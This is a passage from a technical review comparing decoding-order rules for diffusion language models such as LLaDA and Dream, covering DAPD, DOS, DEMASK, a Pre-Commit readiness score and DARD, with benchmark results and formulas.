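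DAPD's main benefit is speed. With five unrelated trivia questions in one prompt, LLaDA with DAPD answered 52.1% correctly in 66 runs, compared with 52.6% in 256 runs when it filled in one token per run. Fast-dLLM, which fills in every position above a confidence threshold, reached 52.1% in 124 runs. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, DAPD scored 36.6% in 45 runs and Fast-dLLM 37.2% in 92. DAPD lost some accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, scoring 71.7% against 76.8%. On small Sudokus and Latin squares, where dependencies are strong, it scored 27.3, slightly below three confidence-based rules, which scored 28.6 to 30.1.

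Zhou, Hu and Huang (2026), in *DOS*, use attention to choose the order. DOS fills in the masked position $m$ that gives the most attention to the revealed positions $U$, which include the prompt:

$$\mathrm{dep}(m) = \sum_{u \in U} \mathrm{Attn}(m, u)$$

The weights are averages over the heads of one layer. Zhou and colleagues reason that a high total means the prediction relies on text already there. They illustrate the idea with a four-token example but, unlike Kim and colleagues, don't test it on data with known dependencies. They acknowledge that attention doesn't necessarily correspond to causal or structural dependence.

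On GSM8K, LLaDA's reported score was 84.3% with DOS, compared with 32% to 34% with the standard rules, and Dream's was 80.2%, compared with about 31%. But when the standard rules worked through the text in blocks of 32 tokens from left to right, they reached almost 83% on LLaDA, slightly below DOS, and 81% to 84% on Dream, slightly above it.

### Decoding rules based on revealing tokens

In a partly masked text, researchers can reverse blank-out by revealing a token at a masked position. Either way, they compare an input that contains the token with one that has a mask in its place. The objection that removal creates unnatural inputs is weaker here, because diffusion language models train on texts with random sets of masked positions. But the missing token doesn't exist yet, so researchers have to decide what to reveal.

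Ringel, Ali and Romano (2026), in *Dependency-Guided Parallel Decoding in Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, reveal tokens drawn from the model's own predictions. Their dependency matrix contains the average effect of revealing position $j$ on the prediction for position $i$:

$$D_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_{y_j}\Big[\mathrm{TV}\big(P(Y_i \mid c),\; P(Y_i \mid c, y_j)\big)\Big]$$

Here $c$ is the text so far, and TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. In the "New York" example, revealing either word raises the probability of the other from 0.5 to 1, so $D_{ij}$ is 0.5.

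Calculating the matrix takes an additional run for every masked position, which would cancel the time saved. Ringel and colleagues therefore calculated the effects for about 500,000 partly masked texts in advance and trained a small predictor on them. It estimates the matrix from the final-layer vectors $h$ of a single run:

$$\hat{D}_{ij} = \sigma\left(\frac{h_i W_Q \cdot h_j W_K}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

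This has the same form as an attention score, but the sigmoid function $\sigma$ gives each pair its own value between 0 and 1, so the values need not sum to 1. Like AT2, the predictor is trained on the results of interventions but computes its scores from a normal run. It has 26 million parameters, far fewer than Dream.

The decoding rule, DEMASK, starts with the leftmost masked position. It then considers positions whose top token has a probability above 0.9 and adds them one at a time, each time choosing the one that depends least on those already selected. It stops before the total dependence exceeds 0.04. Ringel and colleagues prove that this total limits how far the parallel choices can deviate from the model's joint distribution. The proof requires the true dependence matrix and assumes that revealing several tokens together never has a larger effect than the sum of their individual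 effects. In tests on Dream with up to six tokens, fewer than 6% of cases violated this assumption.

It can fail on Kim and colleagues' synthetic data, where $X_1$ and $X_2$ together determine $Y_1$ but neither alone gives any information about it. All the pairwise entries of $D$ would be zero, yet filling in all three positions at once would give a wrong sum two times out of three. An accurate attention graph would prevent them from being filled in together. So would DEMASK's confidence threshold, because each value has a probability of only one third. Revealing one token at a time misses dependence like this, where tokens are informative only together. Removing one at a time instead misses tokens that can replace each other.

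On three benchmarks that Ringel and colleagues hadn't used to tune the rule, Dream averaged 53.3% with DEMASK. Filling in one token at a time by lowest entropy averaged 51.8% and took 1.9 times as long. Filling in one token at a time from left to right averaged 53.0%, so DEMASK's advantage over that order is speed rather than accuracy. Filling in two tokens at a time from left to right, without checking for dependence, lowered the average to 36.2%. The study didn't include DAPD or DOS, so it doesn't show whether revealing tokens works better than reading attention.

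### DOS compared with left-to-right order

Berrayana and colleagues reimplemented DOS on LLaDA and Dream with one token per run and no blocks. They used attention from the first layer, which Zhou and colleagues had found to work well across tasks, and from the last 30% of layers. They also added a baseline that Zhou and colleagues hadn't reported, which fills in the text strictly from left to right.

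They also differed in how they handled end-of-sequence tokens, which mark the end of an answer and fill the remaining space. These tokens are often easy to predict near the end of the available space, so a confidence-based rule may fill them in first and leave too little room for the answer. LLaDA's developers had proposed fixing this by skipping any position where the most likely token is the end-of-sequence token, unless this is true of every masked position.

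| Accuracy (%) | LLaDA, GSM8K | LLaDA, HumanEval | LLaDA, Sudoku | Dream, GSM8K | Dream, HumanEval | Dream, Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest margin, without the fix | 50.3 | 15.9 | 38.2 | 39.7 | 28.7 | 72.2 |
| Largest margin, with the fix | 64.4 | 29.9 | 39.3 | 81.1 | 47.0 | 70.3 |
| Lowest entropy, with the fix | 63.5 | 37.2 | 39.5 | 82.6 | 55.5 | 69.0 |
| DOS, first layer, without the fix | 77.0 | 36.6 | 21.7 | 81.1 | 58.5 | 49.4 |
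| Left to right | 77.0 | 36.6 | 21.7 | 81.1 | 58.5 | 49.4 |

The fix removed DOS's lead on GSM8K with Dream. With LLaDA, it cut the lead over the largest-margin rule from 27 points to 13. The lowest-entropy rule overtook DOS on HumanEval with LLaDA, but only by one problem out of 164. Berrayana and colleagues attribute Zhou and colleagues' larger gains to the missing fix and to shorter texts. The missing fix is the more convincing explanation, because the texts were shorter only on HumanEval and were longer on GSM8K.

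Wherever DOS still had an advantage, left-to-right order had it too. On all seven benchmarks and both models, first-layer DOS without the fix had exactly the same accuracy as the left-to-right baseline. Berrayana and colleagues also measured the share of position pairs that each rule filled in from right to left, which rounded to zero for first-layer DOS on every task. With the later layers, DOS stayed close to left-to-right order on LLaDA and departed from it more on Dream, but without a significant gain in accuracy. On Sudoku it hardly departed from that order, although the dependencies there also run down columns and within boxes.

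Zhou and colleagues' results support this. Dividing a text into blocks doesn't change the order in which a left-to-right rule fills in tokens, and in their first-layer tests on Dream, accuracy was identical with and without blocks on all four benchmarks. A fixed left-to-right order would be as robust to block size as DOS, although they present DOS's robustness as a strength of modelling dependencies.

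Berrayana and colleagues trace the collapse to rotary position embedding, which encodes position by rotating the query and key vectors. This puts an upper limit on attention scores that tends to fall with distance. The masked position right after the prompt is closest to the revealed text, so it tends to get the highest total, and once it is filled in, the next position does. They acknowledge that a falling upper limit doesn't prove that the scores themselves fall. But the first layer gives DOS little information besides position, because all masked positions enter it with the same mask embedding and their queries differ only by the rotation. The scores can reflect where a gap is, but not whether an operand or a result belongs there.

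### A score that uses the true tokens

Berrayana and colleagues then define readiness without using attention. Let $q_v$ be the current prediction for masked position $v$, and let $p_v^{(u)}$ be the prediction after revealing the true token at another masked position $u$. Their Pre-Commit score is the largest change that any single revelation causes:

$$\mu(v) = \max_{u \neq v} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_v^{(u)} \,\|\, q_v\big)$$

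The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero if the prediction stays the same and grows as it changes. Berrayana and colleagues reveal the true token because a model that is confidently wrong about $u$ would barely react to its own guess, which would hide the dependence. Ringel and colleagues' matrix can miss dependence in this way, but this matters less because the matrix is meant to keep parallel choices consistent with what the model would write one token at a time. Since the Pre-Commit score needs the correct answer, it is useful only for analysing decoding rules.

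The score shows when the largest-margin rule already selects tokens that are ready. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the two most likely tokens, the margin is $m(v) = q_v(w_1) - q_v(w_2)$. Berrayana and colleagues prove that if

$$m(v) > \sqrt{2\mu(v)}$$

then revealing any one other token leaves $w_1$ on top. By Pinsker's inequality, a revelation can change the probability of any event by at most $\sqrt{\mu(v)/2}$. Even if $w_1$ loses that much and another token $x$ gains that much,

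$$p_v^{(u)}(w_1) - p_v^{(u)}(x) \;\geq\; q_v(w_1) - q_v(x) - 2\sqrt{\mu(v)/2} \;\geq\; m(v) - \sqrt{2\mu(v)} \;>\; 0$$

The same argument covers revealing $k$ tokens at once if $\mu$ is the largest change from any set of $k$.

Suppose the two possible tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, so the margin is 0.6. If the most influential revelation changes them to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.105 and the right-hand side is 0.46, so the condition holds. If it changes them to 1 and 0, the divergence is 0.223 and the right-hand side is 0.67, so the condition fails. It fails even though the revelation only confirmed the choice, so failing the condition doesn't mean a choice was premature.

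To see how often each rule makes premature choices, Berrayana and colleagues had Dream solve 100 standard 9×9 Sudokus. At every choice, they revealed each of the other masked cells in turn and checked whether the model's top prediction changed.

| Share of choices (and share of those that were correct) | Condition holds | Condition fails, but no revelation changes the choice | A revelation changes the choice |
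|---|---|---|---|
| Largest margin | 62.9% (76.8%) | 13.3% (56.9%) | 23.9% (7.5%) |
| Lowest entropy | 59.7% (77.3%) | 11.6% (61.2%) | 28.7% (12.2%) |
| DOS, same as left to right | 47.4% (73.1%) | 12.1% (70.4%) | 40.5% (20.7%) |

Revealing a single token overturned about 40% of DOS's choices but 24% of the largest-margin rule's. This comparison somewhat favours the largest-margin rule, since predictions with large margins are harder to overturn. Correctness is a more independent test. In the table's combined figures, about 58% of the largest-margin rule's choices were correct, compared with 52% of DOS's, a smaller difference in the same direction.

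Even when the condition held, about a quarter of the choices were wrong. The model may have needed several more tokens to produce the right answer, or earlier mistakes may have caused the error. Berrayana and colleagues conclude that a better rule based on dependence could help mainly where the margin is small relative to the Pre-Commit score, and they advise against building it on attention.

### How much of this applies to attention in general

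Berrayana and colleagues make a strong case against DOS, but their case against attention in general is weaker. DOS adds up a position's attention to all the revealed text, so the total doesn't show whether that attention goes to the tokens that matter for predicting the position. Attention sinks in the prompt may distort the total further, because attention to them counts as reliance on revealed text. DOS also averages all the heads, while the protein studies got much better results by selecting the useful ones. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Berrayana and colleagues tried using value-vector norms or selecting heads.

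DAPD uses attention between pairs of masked positions in the upper layers, where attention recovered the synthetic structure much better than in the first layer. Berrayana and colleagues also tested DAPD, but with one token per run. This tests how well it ranks positions, but not how well it chooses positions that are safe to fill in together, which is its main purpose. Its ranking gave the best result for LLaDA on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, but rarely stood out elsewhere.

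End-of-sequence tokens also complicate DAPD's results. On MBPP, another set of programming tasks, LLaDA scored 40.4% with DAPD and 19% to 26% with three other parallel rules that worked in blocks. When Kim and colleagues suppressed end-of-sequence tokens instead of using blocks, the other rules scored 40% to 41% but needed 105 to 177 runs, compared with DAPD's 38. DAPD's speed advantage is therefore more convincing than its accuracy advantage.

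Kim and colleagues did not correct for end-of-sequence tokens on Dream because they saw no severe problem at 256 tokens. DAPD scored 56% on GSM8K, while the other rules scored 45% to 48%. Berrayana and colleagues found that the correction raised Dream's accuracy at the same length from about 40% to over 80% with the standard rules. They used different prompts and one token per run, but their result suggests that end-of-sequence tokens could explain part of DAPD's lead.

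Asadov and colleagues also point out that LLaDA predicts a token from the vector at that token's position, while Dream predicts it from the vector one position earlier, a convention carried over from the decoder it was built from. The published formulas for DAPD and DOS use the attention weights at the masked position, so on Dream they measure dependence for the wrong target token unless the code shifts the index.

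Asadov and colleagues also tested how much of the lost dependence a rule can predict without measuring it. They estimated $C$ for blocks of four neighbouring positions by revealing the tokens in 64 random orders, then tried to predict it from the separate predictions for each position. For three of the four models they tested, the typical error was 0.7 to 1.2 bits. The prediction works because $C$ can't exceed the sum of the positions' entropies minus the largest one, and in real blocks it was usually about half that maximum. When a model is nearly certain about every position in a block, there is little dependence to lose, which limits how much reading attention or revealing tokens could add. But an error of one bit is as large as the whole dependence in "New York" or "Los Angeles".

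The estimates are also less reliable when a model's predictions aren't consistent with a single joint distribution, because the result depends on the order in which the tokens appear. In the fourth model, an instruction-tuned version of Dream for programming, this problem was so severe for ordinary prose that the estimate no longer measured how much is lost by filling in positions together.

Other decoding rules can mask a token again after filling it in. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Revocable Decoding for Efficient Diffusion Large Language Model Inference*, describe a model that writes "Los Diego" for a city on the coast of Southern California. Checking each word with the other visible would suggest changing both. Their method, DARD, therefore hides an uncertain token and all less certain ones when checking it. In effect, it applies blank-out during decoding, and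 the model attends to mask tokens in place of the hidden words. On a set of image captions, DARD was 2.71 times as fast as Saber, another method that can revise its choices, and wrote better captions. The order matters less when choices can be undone, so a poor measure of dependence does less damage. Berrayana and colleagues left such methods out of their comparison for this reason.
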